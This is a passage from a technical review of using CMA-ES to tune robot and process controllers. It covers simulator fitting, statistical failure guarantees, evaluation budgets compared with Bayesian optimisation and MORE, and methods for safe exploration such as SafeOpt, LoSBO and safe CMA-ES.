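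CMA-ES then ran for ten generations, which took 30,000 simulated walks, and the robot tried the best walk of each generation five times. The robot's speed rose from 19.5 cm/s to 26.3 cm/s with one simulator and 26.9 cm/s with another. A second round with the first simulator brought the total gain to 43%. The robot made only 65 walks per round, including the 15 for the correction. At about 20 seconds each, 30,000 walks on the robot would have taken a week nonstop.

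Hanna and Stone counted a walk as unstable if the robot fell in any of its five trials. This test screens out the worst walks, but passing it is weak evidence of safety. A walk that makes the robot fall in 45% of trials would pass about one time in twenty.

### Fitting the simulator with CMA-ES

Researchers now also use CMA-ES to tune the simulator itself. It adjusts physical parameters such as frictions, inertias and delays to minimize the mismatch between simulated and recorded movements. *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification* (2026), for example, minimizes the squared error in predicting a legged robot's next state, summed over all recorded steps.

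Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, held four-legged robots in the air and moved all their joints at once through a range of frequencies. Each recording lasted 20 to 60 seconds. They typically fitted 49 numbers: the inertia, damping, friction and position offset of each of 12 joints, plus one shared delay. The fitting took 10 to 24 hours, with 4,096 simulations running in parallel on a single graphics card. They then trained walking policies in the fitted simulators that worked on the real robots, without needing to vary the simulated dynamics at random during training, a common way to make policies tolerate simulator errors. They also applied the fitting method to ten further robots.

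Bjelonic and colleagues checked the fitted values by mounting a single motor on a frame and attaching known weights to it. The fitted inertia agreed with the calculated value to within 2% for the rotor and 15% for the added weight. But a simulator can reproduce the recordings with the wrong physical values. Bjelonic and colleagues kept the joints' control gains fixed because otherwise the search could have scaled the gains, inertia and damping together without changing the motion.

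*Sim-to-Real RL for ASVs using SysID* (2026) describes another safeguard. CMA-ES tuned the parameters of a simulator for a small autonomous boat, starting from values estimated in real trials and staying within 30% of them. This limit left some room to compensate for flaws in the simulator while ruling out physically implausible values.

Dao and Fern repeated their spring experiment on a real Unitree Go2 robot by tying a spring to one of its legs. Step-by-step comparison works poorly for walking robots because tiny differences soon make the real and simulated motions diverge, so they compared the overall distributions of joint positions, joint velocities and commands. In an earlier simulated test with heavy noise, this method gave an average error of 19% in the fitted parameters, compared with 86% when the same measurements were matched step by step.

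Dao and Fern recorded 64 four-second walks on the real robot. They used CMA-ES to fit a small network that corrected the affected joint, then retrained the walking policy in the corrected simulator. In tests on the robot, the original policy drifted by more than 2 metres and failed completely at walking to one side. The retrained policy drifted by about 0.4 metres at worst.

*Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning* (2025) notes that fitting a simulator with CMA-ES can take a lot of computing when there are many parameters, and that the fitting happens offline, so it can't follow a system that changes during use. There is also less reason to trust the fitted simulator as tuning moves the controller further from the recorded behaviour. Dao and Fern aim for accuracy only around the movements that the current policy makes. Farchy and colleagues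 had already run into this limit when their walk changed too much for its model to stay accurate.

### Attaching a guarantee

A good average score can hide rare but serious failures. *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) combines an evolution strategy with statistical model checking, which tests a controller on random scenarios until the results support a statement about its failure rate. The method guarantees, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, that the probability of failure is at most ε. A failure is a scenario in which the controller breaks a safety rule or earns less than a stated reward. The paper sets both ε and δ to 1%.

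A scenario consists of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The algorithm first searches for a controller that handles a small set of scenarios, then tests it on new random ones. If the controller fails in a scenario, the algorithm adds that scenario to the original set and resumes the search. If the controller passes enough tests in a row, the algorithm stops.

A controller that fails in more than 1% of scenarios passes N independent tests with a probability below 0.99^N, which falls under 1% at N = 459. Curcio and colleagues report well over 1,000 consecutive passes. The tests beyond 459 are useful because a loop that checks several controllers is more likely to pass a bad one than a single check is.

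Their evolution strategy, like the one Qiu and colleagues used on language models, has no covariance matrix, so it can handle large neural networks. The verification step doesn't depend on that choice, so CMA-ES could supply the candidates for a designed controller with ten gains.

The table shows results for four simulated walking and hopping robots. The figures for the rival methods are average rewards without any guarantee, which puts SMC-ES at a disadvantage in the comparison. The last column shows results with random errors of 1% added to the sensors and motors.

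| Task | Guaranteed reward, SMC-ES | Best average among rivals | Guaranteed reward with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 10,978 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 | 5,766 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 | 4,722 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 | 3,272 |

On six other tasks with a strict speed limit, Curcio and colleagues found controllers that passed the check with no violations. Eight other methods averaged zero violations in only 2 of 48 results, but their designers aimed to limit violations rather than rule them out.

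For the humanoid, the guarantee took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, equivalent to about 10,900 hours on one, while the competing methods needed at most about 20 hours on a single graphics card. On one task, using eight times as many processors (1,024 instead of 128) made the search only four times faster, because the machines spent more of their time exchanging network weights.

The certificate applies to a simulator and an assumed distribution of scenarios. If real disturbances are stronger or more frequent than assumed, the 1% limit on failures no longer holds. Curcio and colleagues leave tests on physical hardware to future work. They write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, but the certificate allows failures in up to 1% of scenarios. For a traffic signal with one scenario per day, that would permit failures on three or four days a year.

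### Searching for failures in a fixed controller

An engineer can also hold the controller fixed and search for the disturbances w that maximize its cost c(θ, w). CMA-ES suits this task when a few continuous numbers describe the disturbance, such as the timing, direction and strength of a push. Any failure it finds proves that the controller can fail in that simulator, but the search can miss failures, so finding none doesn't prove that there are none.

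Curcio and colleagues checked 25 published policies from a public library on the same four robots, testing only whether each robot avoided unsafe states such as falling. Nineteen failed, including all four for the humanoid. The check used random sampling rather than an evolution strategy. One bad scenario was enough to fail a policy, so some of the nineteen may fail only rarely.

Random sampling can easily miss very rare failures. If a controller fails in one scenario out of 10,000, then 459 random tests have less than a 5% chance of exposing the failure. CMA-ES could find it faster if the cost measures how close the robot came to falling, not just whether it fell.

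A directed search can't estimate how often failures occur, because it concentrates on bad scenarios. It also needs limits on the disturbances, since a strong enough push will knock over any robot. And it can exploit simulator errors just as tuning does, so an engineer who finds a failure still has to check whether the real system could fail the same way.

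## How many episodes does it need, and how does that compare with other methods?

The number of episodes in a search is

episodes = λ × r × G,

where λ is the population size, r is the number of episodes averaged for each candidate and G is the number of generations. Hansen's defaults set λ to 6, 8 and 10 for two, four and ten parameters. G depends on the problem, but three time constants of the covariance matrix C make a reasonable planning figure, because by then less than 5% of the starting matrix remains. That takes 12, 23 and 77 generations.

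| Parameters | Repeats r | Episodes | At one minute each | At one day each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 72 | 1.2 hours | 2.4 months |
| 2 | 10 | 720 | 12 hours | 2 years |
| 4 | 1 | 184 | 3.1 hours | 6 months |
| 4 | 10 | 1,840 | 1.3 days | 5 years |
| 10 | 1 | 770 | 12.8 hours | 2.1 years |
| 10 | 10 | 7,700 | 5.3 days | 21 years |

These times assume a single system that runs one episode after another without a break. A real building or road junction can run only one episode at a time, but a simulator on 100 processors could run a whole generation at once. The search in the last row would then finish in 77 minutes if each episode took a minute.

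A search that starts near good gains can stop much earlier, as Henclová's engine searches did when they started from the engineer's values. But even the first update takes λ × r episodes, which is 100 for ten parameters and ten repeats.

### What remains of an episode

Recording the water tank's temperature once a second produces 21,600 readings over six one-hour episodes. CMA-ES reduces each episode to one objective value and uses only the ranking of the six values. Six candidates can be ranked in 720 ways, so the update receives at most log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits of information, or about 1.6 bits per hour of heating. The ranking omits when the water overshot its target temperature and how much worse the last candidate was than the others.

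After the update, the program discards the candidates and their costs. Earlier generations influence the search only through m, σ, C and the two evolution paths, which total ten numbers when tuning two gains. If generation 12 tries almost the same gains as generation 3, CMA-ES can't look up the earlier result.

Because CMA-ES needs only a single number from each episode, it requires no access to the system's internal state and no knowledge of the control law. It can tune a manufacturer's secret controller, or several nested controllers that run at different speeds, as long as someone can set the parameters and measure the result. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) points out the same advantage for Bayesian optimisation.

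Bayesian optimisation also works from one cost per episode, but it keeps the actual values and all the past trials. Its statistical model is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar parameters have similar costs. After k trials, the model predicts a mean cost μ_k(θ) and an uncertainty s_k(θ) for every parameter vector θ. One simple rule then picks the next trial by minimising

μ_k(θ) − β s_k(θ),

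where a larger β sends the search to less familiar regions. Stenger and colleagues suggest starting with about n + 4 trials, which is six for the tank. After these six trials, CMA-ES would make its first update and then run six more before its second. Bayesian optimisation chooses the seventh trial from six results and the eighth from seven.

The drawback is computing time, which grows with the cube of the number of trials in the standard Gaussian-process calculation. Twice as many trials therefore take eight times the work, and the program repeats the calculation after each trial. This hardly matters if a trial takes a day, but the calculation can take up most of the total time if each trial is a simulation that takes a tenth of a second.

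Reinforcement-learning methods such as policy gradients and Q-learning learn from the individual time steps within an episode, but they can still need a lot of data because they often have to train a large neural network. According to Stenger and colleagues, deep reinforcement learning without a model of the system typically needs millions of interactions, while tuning an established controller structure may take only tens of experiments. However, an interaction is only one time step. At one step per second, a million interactions take less than twelve days, far less than the 4,600 simulated days that CMA-ES used in the traffic study. Learning from every step can reduce the data needed the most when the policy is also small, as it was for the online methods in that study.

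Schoellig and colleagues add that methods that learn a model of the system's dynamics typically need fewer samples than methods that don't. CMA-ES can also use such a model, as described below.

### Noise makes the ranking unreliable

Averaging out the noise takes more episodes as the search converges. Near a smooth minimum, the differences in objective value between candidates shrink with the square of σ, so halving σ makes them four times smaller. Ranking the candidates as reliably then takes sixteen times as many repeats. An engineer who needed ten repeats per candidate would need 160 after one halving and 2,560 after two. On a noisy system, it is usually better to stop while σ is still fairly large.

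A larger population is an alternative to more repeats per candidate. Individual ranks stay unreliable, but the mean of the search distribution moves by an average over more candidates, so many of the errors cancel. A lower learning rate also helps, because the distribution moves only part of the way in each generation and the errors of successive generations can cancel. Both methods require extra episodes.

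Nomura, Akimoto and Ono (2024) automate the second option in *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation*. They argue that noisy problems and problems with many local minima require a small learning rate, and that the performance of CMA-ES on them still depends considerably on its settings. Their version adjusts the learning rate to keep the signal-to-noise ratio constant. In their experiments, it worked well on both kinds of problem without extensive tuning of the rate. The user has one less setting to tune, but the method can't add information that the episodes don't contain.

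Noise also biases selection towards risky controllers. Suppose one controller always has a loss of 2, while another has a loss of 1 in 60% of episodes and 7 in the rest, for an average of 3.4. If each runs once, the risky one ranks first 60% of the time despite its higher average loss. A larger population doesn't help, because each risky candidate still has a 60% chance of beating each safe one. Averaging over ten episodes per controller does help, because it reduces the risky one's chance of ranking first to about 5%.

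Hüttenrauch and Neumann found this bias in simulated robot tasks (*Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, 2022). In one, a seven-jointed arm had to return a table-tennis ball as close as possible to the far edge of the table. The ball's speed varied at random, so a robust stroke had to aim a little short. The search had 14 parameters and drew 55 candidates per generation, five times the default. CMA-ES ended with strokes that returned only about 60% of the balls, while MORE, a rival method, returned nearly all of them.

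### MORE, a method without ranks

MORE (Model-based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search) dates from 2015, and Hüttenrauch and Neumann tested an improved version. Like CMA-ES, it draws candidates from a normal distribution, but it fits a quadratic model to their actual costs by least squares:

Ĵ(x) = ½ xᵀAx − aᵀx + constant.

It then chooses the distribution with the lowest expected cost under this model, subject to limits on how far the mean and the covariance matrix may change in one update. Write Σ for the full covariance matrix, σ²C in the notation of CMA-ES. The updates are

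m ← (ηΣ⁻¹ + A)⁻¹(ηΣ⁻¹m + a)

Σ⁻¹ ← Σ⁻¹ + A/ν.

The program computes η and ν from the limits. A large η keeps the mean near its old position, and an η close to zero would move it straight to the minimum of the model, A⁻¹a. The second update narrows the cloud in the directions where the model curves upwards most strongly. MORE also uses the evolution path from CMA-ES to adjust the overall width.

Least squares treats a lucky score as one noisy measurement among many, so the fitted surface approximates the average cost. In the example above, it would estimate the gamble's average cost at about 3.4.

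Methods that use the actual objective values can also find the shape of the valley in fewer evaluations than methods that use only ranks. A quadratic model has 6, 15 and 66 coefficients for two, four and ten parameters. MORE fits the full model once it has 10% more evaluations than coefficients, which means 7, 17 and 73 evaluations. In CMA-ES, one time constant of the covariance matrix C takes 25, 62 and 257 evaluations, about three and a half times as many.

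That advantage did not make MORE faster overall when there was no noise. Hüttenrauch and Neumann compared the methods on 24 standard test functions with up to 40 parameters and found broadly similar results. MORE did better on some functions with long, narrow valleys and worse on functions that a quadratic fits badly. On a function with many local minima, it often settled in a poor minimum.

With noise, the outcome depended on whether a cautious strategy existed. In a second task, an arm with five links had to reach deep into a hole whose depth varied by about two centimetres. CMA-ES quickly found a movement that went deep, but it could not handle the uncertainty near the bottom. MORE found a more conservative movement with a higher expected reward. In a third task, the arm threw a ball into a cup with random errors at release. No strategy could avoid those errors, and CMA-ES also found a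 good throw.

These tests somewhat favour MORE, since its developers designed them, and CMA-ES appears to have ranked candidates on single episodes. Running each candidate ten times might have removed much of the bias towards risky candidates, but would have taken ten times as many episodes. The results are a good reason not to rank candidates on single noisy episodes when rare bad outcomes matter.

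### Fifty to 125 evaluations

*Benchmark of Bayesian Optimization and Metaheuristics for Control Engineering Tuning Problems* (Stenger and Abel, 2022) compared 18 methods on ten simulated tasks with two to five parameters. Every method except an exhaustive grid had the same small budget of 25 evaluations per parameter, which gave CMA-ES about 8 generations for two parameters and 15 for five.

The table shows how far each method typically ended from the best known solution, relative to random search. A score of 0 means the method matched that solution, and 1 means it did no better than random search. Pattern search tries steps in fixed directions and shortens them when none improves the result. BADS combines pattern search with Bayesian optimisation.

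| Task | Parameters | CMA-ES | Bayesian optimisation (MATLAB) | Pattern search | BADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing robot | 2 | 0.38 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Coupled water tanks | 2 | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Milling tool | 2 | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Underwater vehicle, guidance | 3 | 1.55 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Car suspension | 3 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
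| Balancing robot | 4 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Inverted pendulum | 4 | 0.89 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Underwater vehicle, position estimate | 4 | 3.36 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Autonomous driving | 5 | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

CMA-ES did worse than random search on three of the ten tasks and worse than MATLAB's Bayesian optimisation on all ten, though only slightly on two. Most of the cost functions had one dominant valley, so a method could do well by searching locally. This suited pattern search, which was the best method overall on the two-parameter tasks. BADS was best on the others. On both tasks where simulated sensor errors covered the valley with small ripples, CMA-ES did worse than random search.

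The practical differences were often modest. The recommended methods, pattern search for two parameters and BADS for more, lowered the controller's cost by an average of 6.6% compared with random search (range 1% to 16.1%). They still missed the best known cost by more than 10% on two of the four-parameter tasks, so 25 evaluations per parameter can be too few for any of these methods. All the methods ran with their software's default settings, and a better starting step-size might have helped CMA-ES. The costs were deterministic, so the benchmark provides no evidence about repeated episodes.

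Budgets of this size are realistic on hardware. *Local Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning with Crash Constraints* (von Rohr, Stenger and colleagues, 2024) tuned the water-level controller of a laboratory rig with three connected tanks. The method chooses a few trials that best reduce the uncertainty about the slope of the error at the current gains, then takes a step that should lower the error. With two gains, it lowered the tracking error by about 33% in 33 trials, which took an hour and a half. Most of the improvement came in the first three steps. With five parameters, it lowered the error by about 50% in 54 trials and 2.7 hours. In the same number of trials, CMA-ES with default populations would have completed five generations for two gains and six for five parameters.

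These runs did not include CMA-ES. In simulations of the same rig, von Rohr and colleagues compared their method only with random search. Random search solved the two-gain problems in a few trials and was usually faster than their method, but it fell far behind on problems with more parameters (up to eight).

Bayesian optimisation has become the usual choice for such work. Stenger and colleagues reviewed 110 papers that used it to tune controllers or robots on hardware, and Schoellig and colleagues give it a section of their review but mention evolutionary search only in a list of alternatives. These reviews are not independent of the benchmark, because Stenger led both the benchmark and the Bayesian review, and Schoellig and Trimpe co-wrote both reviews. Stenger and colleagues also say the field still lacks standard benchmarks for controller tuning.

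### Where the order reverses

CMA-ES looks much better when simulations are fast and the controller has many parameters. In *Gradient-free Multi-domain Optimization for Autonomous Systems*, Zheng, Betz and Mangharam (2022) optimised more than 100 parameters for a simulated race car. Most of these shifted points on the racing line, and the others set speeds, controller gains, the car's mass and its centre of gravity. They allowed each method 9,600 simulations.

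CMA-ES reached a two-lap time of 66.69 seconds. Most of the other methods, which included particle swarm optimisation, two versions of differential evolution and a simple evolutionary method that creates one candidate at a time, ended between 95 and 115 seconds. Changing the population size of CMA-ES from 24 to values between 6 and 96 gave times between 67.9 and 73.8 seconds, so even its worst setting beat most of the other methods. With default learning rates, the search would have replaced only about a third of the covariance matrix C by the end, so much of the advantage probably came from adapting the mean and step-size.

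The experiment did not include Bayesian optimisation, but the timing suggests it would have struggled. CMA-ES ran all 9,600 simulations in about 25 minutes on one desktop processor, or 0.16 seconds each. If a Bayesian optimiser had spent ten seconds choosing each candidate, the choices alone would have taken 27 hours. Its statistical model would also have had to describe a surface in more than 100 dimensions.

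Even with the large budget, CMA-ES needed a sensible search region. When Zheng and colleagues widened the limits on five parameters, for example allowing masses from 1 to 10 kg instead of 3 to 4, CMA-ES used all 9,600 simulations without finding a car that completed two laps. The fast solutions were also sensitive to very small random changes in the parameters, which made the car fail in 30–40% of runs.

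It is uncertain how many evaluations CMA-ES needs to overtake Bayesian optimisation, because no experiment here runs both on one controller from fifty evaluations to ten thousand. Stenger and Abel cite a comparison on synthetic functions in which Bayesian optimisation did best with up to five parameters and 10 to 20 evaluations per parameter. In their own benchmark, it stayed ahead of CMA-ES up to 25 evaluations per parameter. For a controller with two to five gains, CMA-ES therefore probably needs a larger budget than that to overtake it, if it ever does. With a hundred parameters and thousands of fast simulations, CMA-ES is a strong choice.

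Between these cases, the time per evaluation matters as much as the number of parameters. Suppose an engineer has ten gains to tune and can run 770 evaluations. If each takes a tenth of a second, CMA-ES can finish before a Bayesian optimiser has chosen many sets of gains to try. The optimiser's computing time is irrelevant when each evaluation takes a day, so the method that improves the controller more per evaluation has the advantage.

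### Replacing real episodes with predictions

CMA-ES can also make better use of past trials with a surrogate model, which is fitted to the costs of earlier evaluations. Its predictions help rank new candidates, so the system has to run fewer of them. Hüttenrauch and Neumann describe two such variants, which turn the model's predictions back into ranks, whereas MORE uses the fitted coefficients directly.

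How much the model reduces the number of evaluations depends on how many candidates it can rank correctly. If the system had to test only one candidate in three, the 770 evaluations for ten parameters would fall to about 260. But a full quadratic model for ten parameters needs at least 66 evaluations to fit, which is nearly seven default generations. A linear model needs only 11, but it has no curvature and so no minimum. All of these counts are higher when the evaluations are noisy.

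A model of the system's dynamics can save far more episodes because it learns from every time step. Lambert, Wilcox and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Accurate Long-term Dynamics for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, using a simulated cart that balances a pole with four feedback gains. They trained a neural network to predict the cart's state at any later time from its current state and the gains. CMA-ES then searched for good gains using only the network's predictions. They ran the best gains once on the cart, updated the network with the new data, and repeated the cycle.

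This solved the task in two to four trials, consistently over 25 repetitions and faster than Bayesian optimisation. CMA-ES with four parameters would need eight trials for its first update if it were applied directly to the cart. Using the model would save about 180 episodes compared with the 184 in the planning table. That estimate is based on a default schedule, because Lambert and colleagues did not run CMA-ES on the cart itself.

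One trial of 200 steps contains 19,900 pairs of an earlier and a later state, and the network can learn from all of them. Because the pairs overlap heavily, they give much less information than 19,900 independent measurements would, but more than a single cost value does. Lambert and colleagues compared the network with a Gaussian process that predicted the total reward directly from the gains and the starting state. Over 100 simulated runs of the cart, the mean squared error was 0.010 for the network and 0.884 for the Gaussian process. For a robot arm with five joints, the errors were 0.005 and 0.127, respectively. They did not use CMA-ES to tune the arm.

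Unlike direct CMA-ES, the network needs measurements of the system's state throughout each trial. It also assumes that the gains stay fixed during a trial, and the search can exploit the network's errors as it can a simulator's. A cart with four gains is also an easy test. Hanna and Stone's walking robot, which made only 65 real walks per round of tuning, is stronger evidence that the reduction in trials can carry over to hardware.

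## Why is its exploration a risk on a live system?

Even a search that needs only a few real trials can do damage in the first one. Ault and colleagues kept CMA-ES offline partly because it needs many episodes, but also because it explores erratically. When some candidates failed to clear the cars in simulated traffic runs, they used only computing time, but on a live system people have to put up with every controller the search proposes.

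### What makes the exploration erratic

CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so it can generate any combination of gains, including negative gains and gains ten times too high, unless something outside the algorithm blocks them.

Candidates don't cluster around the mean either. In coordinates scaled so that C is the identity matrix, a typical candidate lies about σ√n from the mean, which is roughly 3σ for ten gains and 10σ for a hundred. With ten gains, only about one candidate in 5,800 lies within σ of the mean. The mean is the search's best estimate so far, but the standard algorithm never runs it. Near a quadratic minimum with Hessian H, an average candidate costs

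½σ² tr(HC)

more than the mean, where tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix. The owner of a real tank pays this surcharge in every trial, even when the mean is already at the optimum. CMA-ES uses the costs only to choose later candidates, so it works towards a good final controller and does nothing to limit regret.

The program also draws all the candidates in a generation independently, before it tests any of them. If the second of six makes the water dangerously hot, one of the remaining four may have almost the same gains. At the end of the generation, the failed candidate ranks last, and its negative weight slightly narrows the sampling distribution in that candidate's direction. But the algorithm doesn't keep track of which gains are safe, so it can try the same bad gains again later.

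Finally, the step-size grows when successive moves of the mean point the same way. If the evolution path p_σ is twice its expected length, the tank's σ rises by 36% in one generation. In many control loops, raising the gain keeps reducing the error until the loop starts to oscillate, so CMA-ES may be taking larger steps as it approaches that limit. If every candidate in a generation crashes and receives the same penalty, Hansen's sample program treats the tie as a plateau and widens the search further.

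### A gain with a stability limit

Suppose a loop becomes unstable when its gain exceeds 1.6, and CMA-ES samples the gain with a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3. The limit is two standard deviations above the mean, so one sample fails with probability p = 2.3%. The probability of at least one failure in N samples is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

A generation of six has N = 6, and twenty generations have N = 120. The table shows the result for several fixed distributions.

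| Mean | Standard deviation | One sample | One generation | Twenty generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 2.3% | 13% | 94% |
| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.13% | 0.8% | 15% |
| 1.0 | 0.15 | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.3 | 0.3 | 16% | 65% | over 99.9% |
| 1.3 | 0.15 | 2.3% | 13% | 94% |

The probability of failure depends only on how many standard deviations the mean is from the limit, so moving the mean to 1.3 cancels the benefit of halving the spread. In a real search, both change together. If the mean stays at 1.0 and the spread starts at 0.3 and shrinks by 5% per generation, the probability of a failure within twenty generations is 40%, compared with 94% if the spread stays constant. If the best gain is 1.5, however, the mean moves towards it, and once it gets there the spread has to fall to 0.05 for the limit to be two standard deviations away again.

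More parameters make failures more likely. If ten gains vary independently and each has its own limit two standard deviations from the mean, 21% of candidates exceed at least one limit. A default generation of ten candidates therefore has a 90% chance of containing at least one failure.

### Penalties and limits

A penalty for crashing can't prevent the first crash, because a controller has to run before it can be scored. Increasing the penalty doesn't help once the crashed candidate ranks last, because CMA-ES uses only the candidates' ranks.

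*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) distinguishes safety constraints from ordinary ones. A search can violate an ordinary constraint any number of times, and the only consequence is a bad score. A safety constraint limits the number of violations, often to zero, and the search must stop once it exceeds that limit. *CMA-ES for Safe Optimization* (Uchida, Hamano and colleagues, 2024) suggests that for robots, the limit might be the number of spare machines.

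Better handling of ordinary constraints does not remove this risk. In *Classification-Based Linear Surrogate Modeling of Constraints for AL-CMA-ES*, Girardin, Hansen and colleagues (2025) train a classifier to predict whether a candidate will violate a constraint. It works even when the only feedback is pass or fail, which would suit a robot that either falls or doesn't. But a classifier needs examples of failure to learn where the boundary lies. Uchida and colleagues tested the underlying method, which adjusts its penalties during the search, as one of their baselines, and it kept making unsafe evaluations throughout the run.

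Box limits restrict the gains before a trial. In the example, keeping the gain below 1.5 prevents every failure, provided the engineer knows the limit of 1.6 and that limit doesn't change. With several gains, a box also leaves out many safe settings unless the safe region is roughly box-shaped. Suppose two positive scaled gains are safe whenever their sum is below 2. The largest box inside this triangle covers half of its area, and the best gains may lie in the other half. With ten gains and a similar limit on their sum, the largest box covers only 0.04% of the safe region.

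Another remedy, violation avoidance, dates from 2009. Before testing a candidate, the program finds the nearest controller already tried. If that controller was unsafe, the program draws a new candidate instead. This can reduce repeated failures, but as long as all past trials were safe, every new candidate passes, however far it is from them. In tests by Uchida and colleagues, adding this rule to CMA-ES did not significantly reduce the number of unsafe evaluations early in the search.

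### A small step-size on a real pendulum

Starting with a small σ is the simplest precaution. In the example, halving σ to 0.15 cuts the risk over twenty generations from 94% to 0.4% if the mean doesn't move. However, a smaller σ also slows the search and makes candidates harder to rank under noise.

*Cautious Bayesian Optimization for Efficient and Scalable Policy Search* (Fröhlich, Zeilinger and Klenske, 2020) tested this on a Furuta pendulum, which stands upright at the end of a horizontal arm turned by a motor. The controller had to keep the pendulum balanced while the arm followed a sine wave. This controller was a neural network trained in simulation to imitate a stabilising controller, and only the weights of its last layer were tuned. An episode ended after 20 seconds or when the pendulum fell.

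With an initial σ of 0.1, measured as a fraction of each weight's permitted range, CMA-ES often made the pendulum unstable and came close to damaging the equipment. Fröhlich and colleagues therefore ran the full experiment with an initial σ of 0.05. Average performance during the search improved, but the final controller was slightly worse.

Even if σ starts small, it can grow during the search. In a simulated task where a car has to climb out of a valley, Fröhlich and colleagues saw CMA-ES widen its distribution, which lowered the average performance.

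Their own method, confidence region Bayesian optimisation (CRBO), limits every step instead of just the first. It fits a Gaussian process to all past trials and considers only controllers for which the model's uncertainty is small enough:

s_k(θ) ≤ γ s₀.

Here s₀ is the model's uncertainty far from any data, and the user chooses γ between 0 and 1. The permitted region starts as a small ball around the initial controller and grows as trials add information. For one common type of Gaussian process, each new controller lies within approximately

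r₀ = ℓ √(−ln(1 − γ²))

of one that has already run, where ℓ is the distance over which the model expects the cost to change noticeably. With γ = 0.5, r₀ is 0.54ℓ. If the cost can't change by more than L per unit of distance, the next trial costs at most r₀L more than the nearest earlier one. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest estimating L from the data, and warn that an estimate that is too low can break this bound. They describe the method as cautious and do not claim that it is safe.

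In ten runs of each method on the pendulum, CRBO performed much better than CMA-ES, both during the search and at the end. CMA-ES had one advantage, because its σ was chosen in short trials on the pendulum itself, while CRBO used a value of γ based on simulations. However, CRBO's developers ran the test, and they used only one small laboratory device.

They also tuned 112 parameters of a simulated robot arm that threw a basketball. CRBO was the only method whose average performance rose steadily at every exploration setting they tried. CMA-ES and the other two methods failed drastically when initial exploration was wide, although one of them, TuRBO, ended with a slightly better throw than CRBO at a moderate setting.

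### SafeOpt and its assumptions

SafeOpt, a Bayesian optimisation method introduced in 2015, is designed to avoid all unsafe trials. It needs at least one controller already known to be safe, called a safe seed, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how much a safety measure can change per unit change in the parameters.

Take the tank and a single scaled gain, and suppose that the temperature must never overshoot its target by more than h = 5 °C. At a gain of 1.0, the model is confident that the overshoot is at most 2 °C. If L is 10 °C per unit of gain, the overshoot can't reach 5 °C within a distance of 0.3, so every gain from 0.7 to 1.3 is safe. In general, SafeOpt accepts a new parameter vector θ′ if some θ in its safe set satisfies

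‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ (h − u(θ))/L,

where u(θ) = μ_k(θ) + β s_k(θ) is the model's upper confidence limit for the safety measure at θ. If a trial at 1.3 then shows an overshoot of at most 3 °C, the safe set extends to 1.5. SafeOpt chooses among gains that could be the best and gains that could enlarge the safe set, and tests the one it is most uncertain about.

In 2016, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause tuned a quadrotor's flight controller with a variant that doesn't need L. It accepts θ′ if the upper confidence limit at θ′ is below h. Stenger and colleagues credit Berkenkamp's work that year with introducing safe Bayesian optimisation to control and robotics. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, acknowledge the work's reported success but point out that it set β to 2 as a rule of thumb. The guarantee holds only if β is calculated from the data and from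 a bound on the norm of the true safety function, which measures how large and how wiggly the function is.

To see whether this matters, Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function with one parameter. It tried an unsafe point in 2,862 runs with β = 2, and in none with β calculated from the correct norm of 10. When they gave the algorithm an incorrect norm of 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although the guarantee would have allowed about 100.

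Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, know of no way to derive a bound on the norm from ordinary engineering knowledge. They conclude that nobody can currently ensure the safety of methods that depend on such a bound. Choosing a very high value doesn't help, because the confidence limits become so wide that the search may never leave its seed. *PACSBO* (2024) and *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) estimate the norm from data, and the later paper proves a safety guarantee for its algorithm. Both still assume that the true function belongs to the class of functions the model can represent.

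Fiedler and colleagues instead base safety on two quantities that engineers can interpret, the Lipschitz constant L and the largest possible measurement error E. After a trial at θ with a measured safety value y, their method LoSBO accepts any θ′ for which

y + E + L‖θ′ − θ‖ ≤ h.

If L and E are correct and the seed is safe, every trial is certain to be safe. The Gaussian process now only helps choose among the safe candidates, so a poor model can waste trials but can't make them unsafe.

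*Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) used a version of this method to tune three controller parameters on an Opel Astra. Performance improved by about 28% over the starting point, with no safety violations. The Lipschitz constant came from expert knowledge and simulations. Faults in the communication protocol corrupted some measurements and misled the optimiser, which shows that an assumed limit on measurement errors can fail on real equipment.

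### A safe version of CMA-ES

SafeOpt usually searches a grid, which restricts it to a few parameters. With 20 values for each of five gains, the grid already has 3.2 million points. Uchida and colleagues therefore added a safe region to CMA-ES. They measure distances in the coordinates

z = C^(−1/2)(x − m)/σ,

in which the cloud of candidates is round. Around each recent safe trial, they draw a ball of radius (h − s(x))/L, where s(x) is the measured value of the safety function. The algorithm moves any candidate outside all the balls to the nearest point inside one, and only then tests it. It starts from the best of the safe seeds and reduces the initial σ so that about 90% of the first candidates should need no correction.

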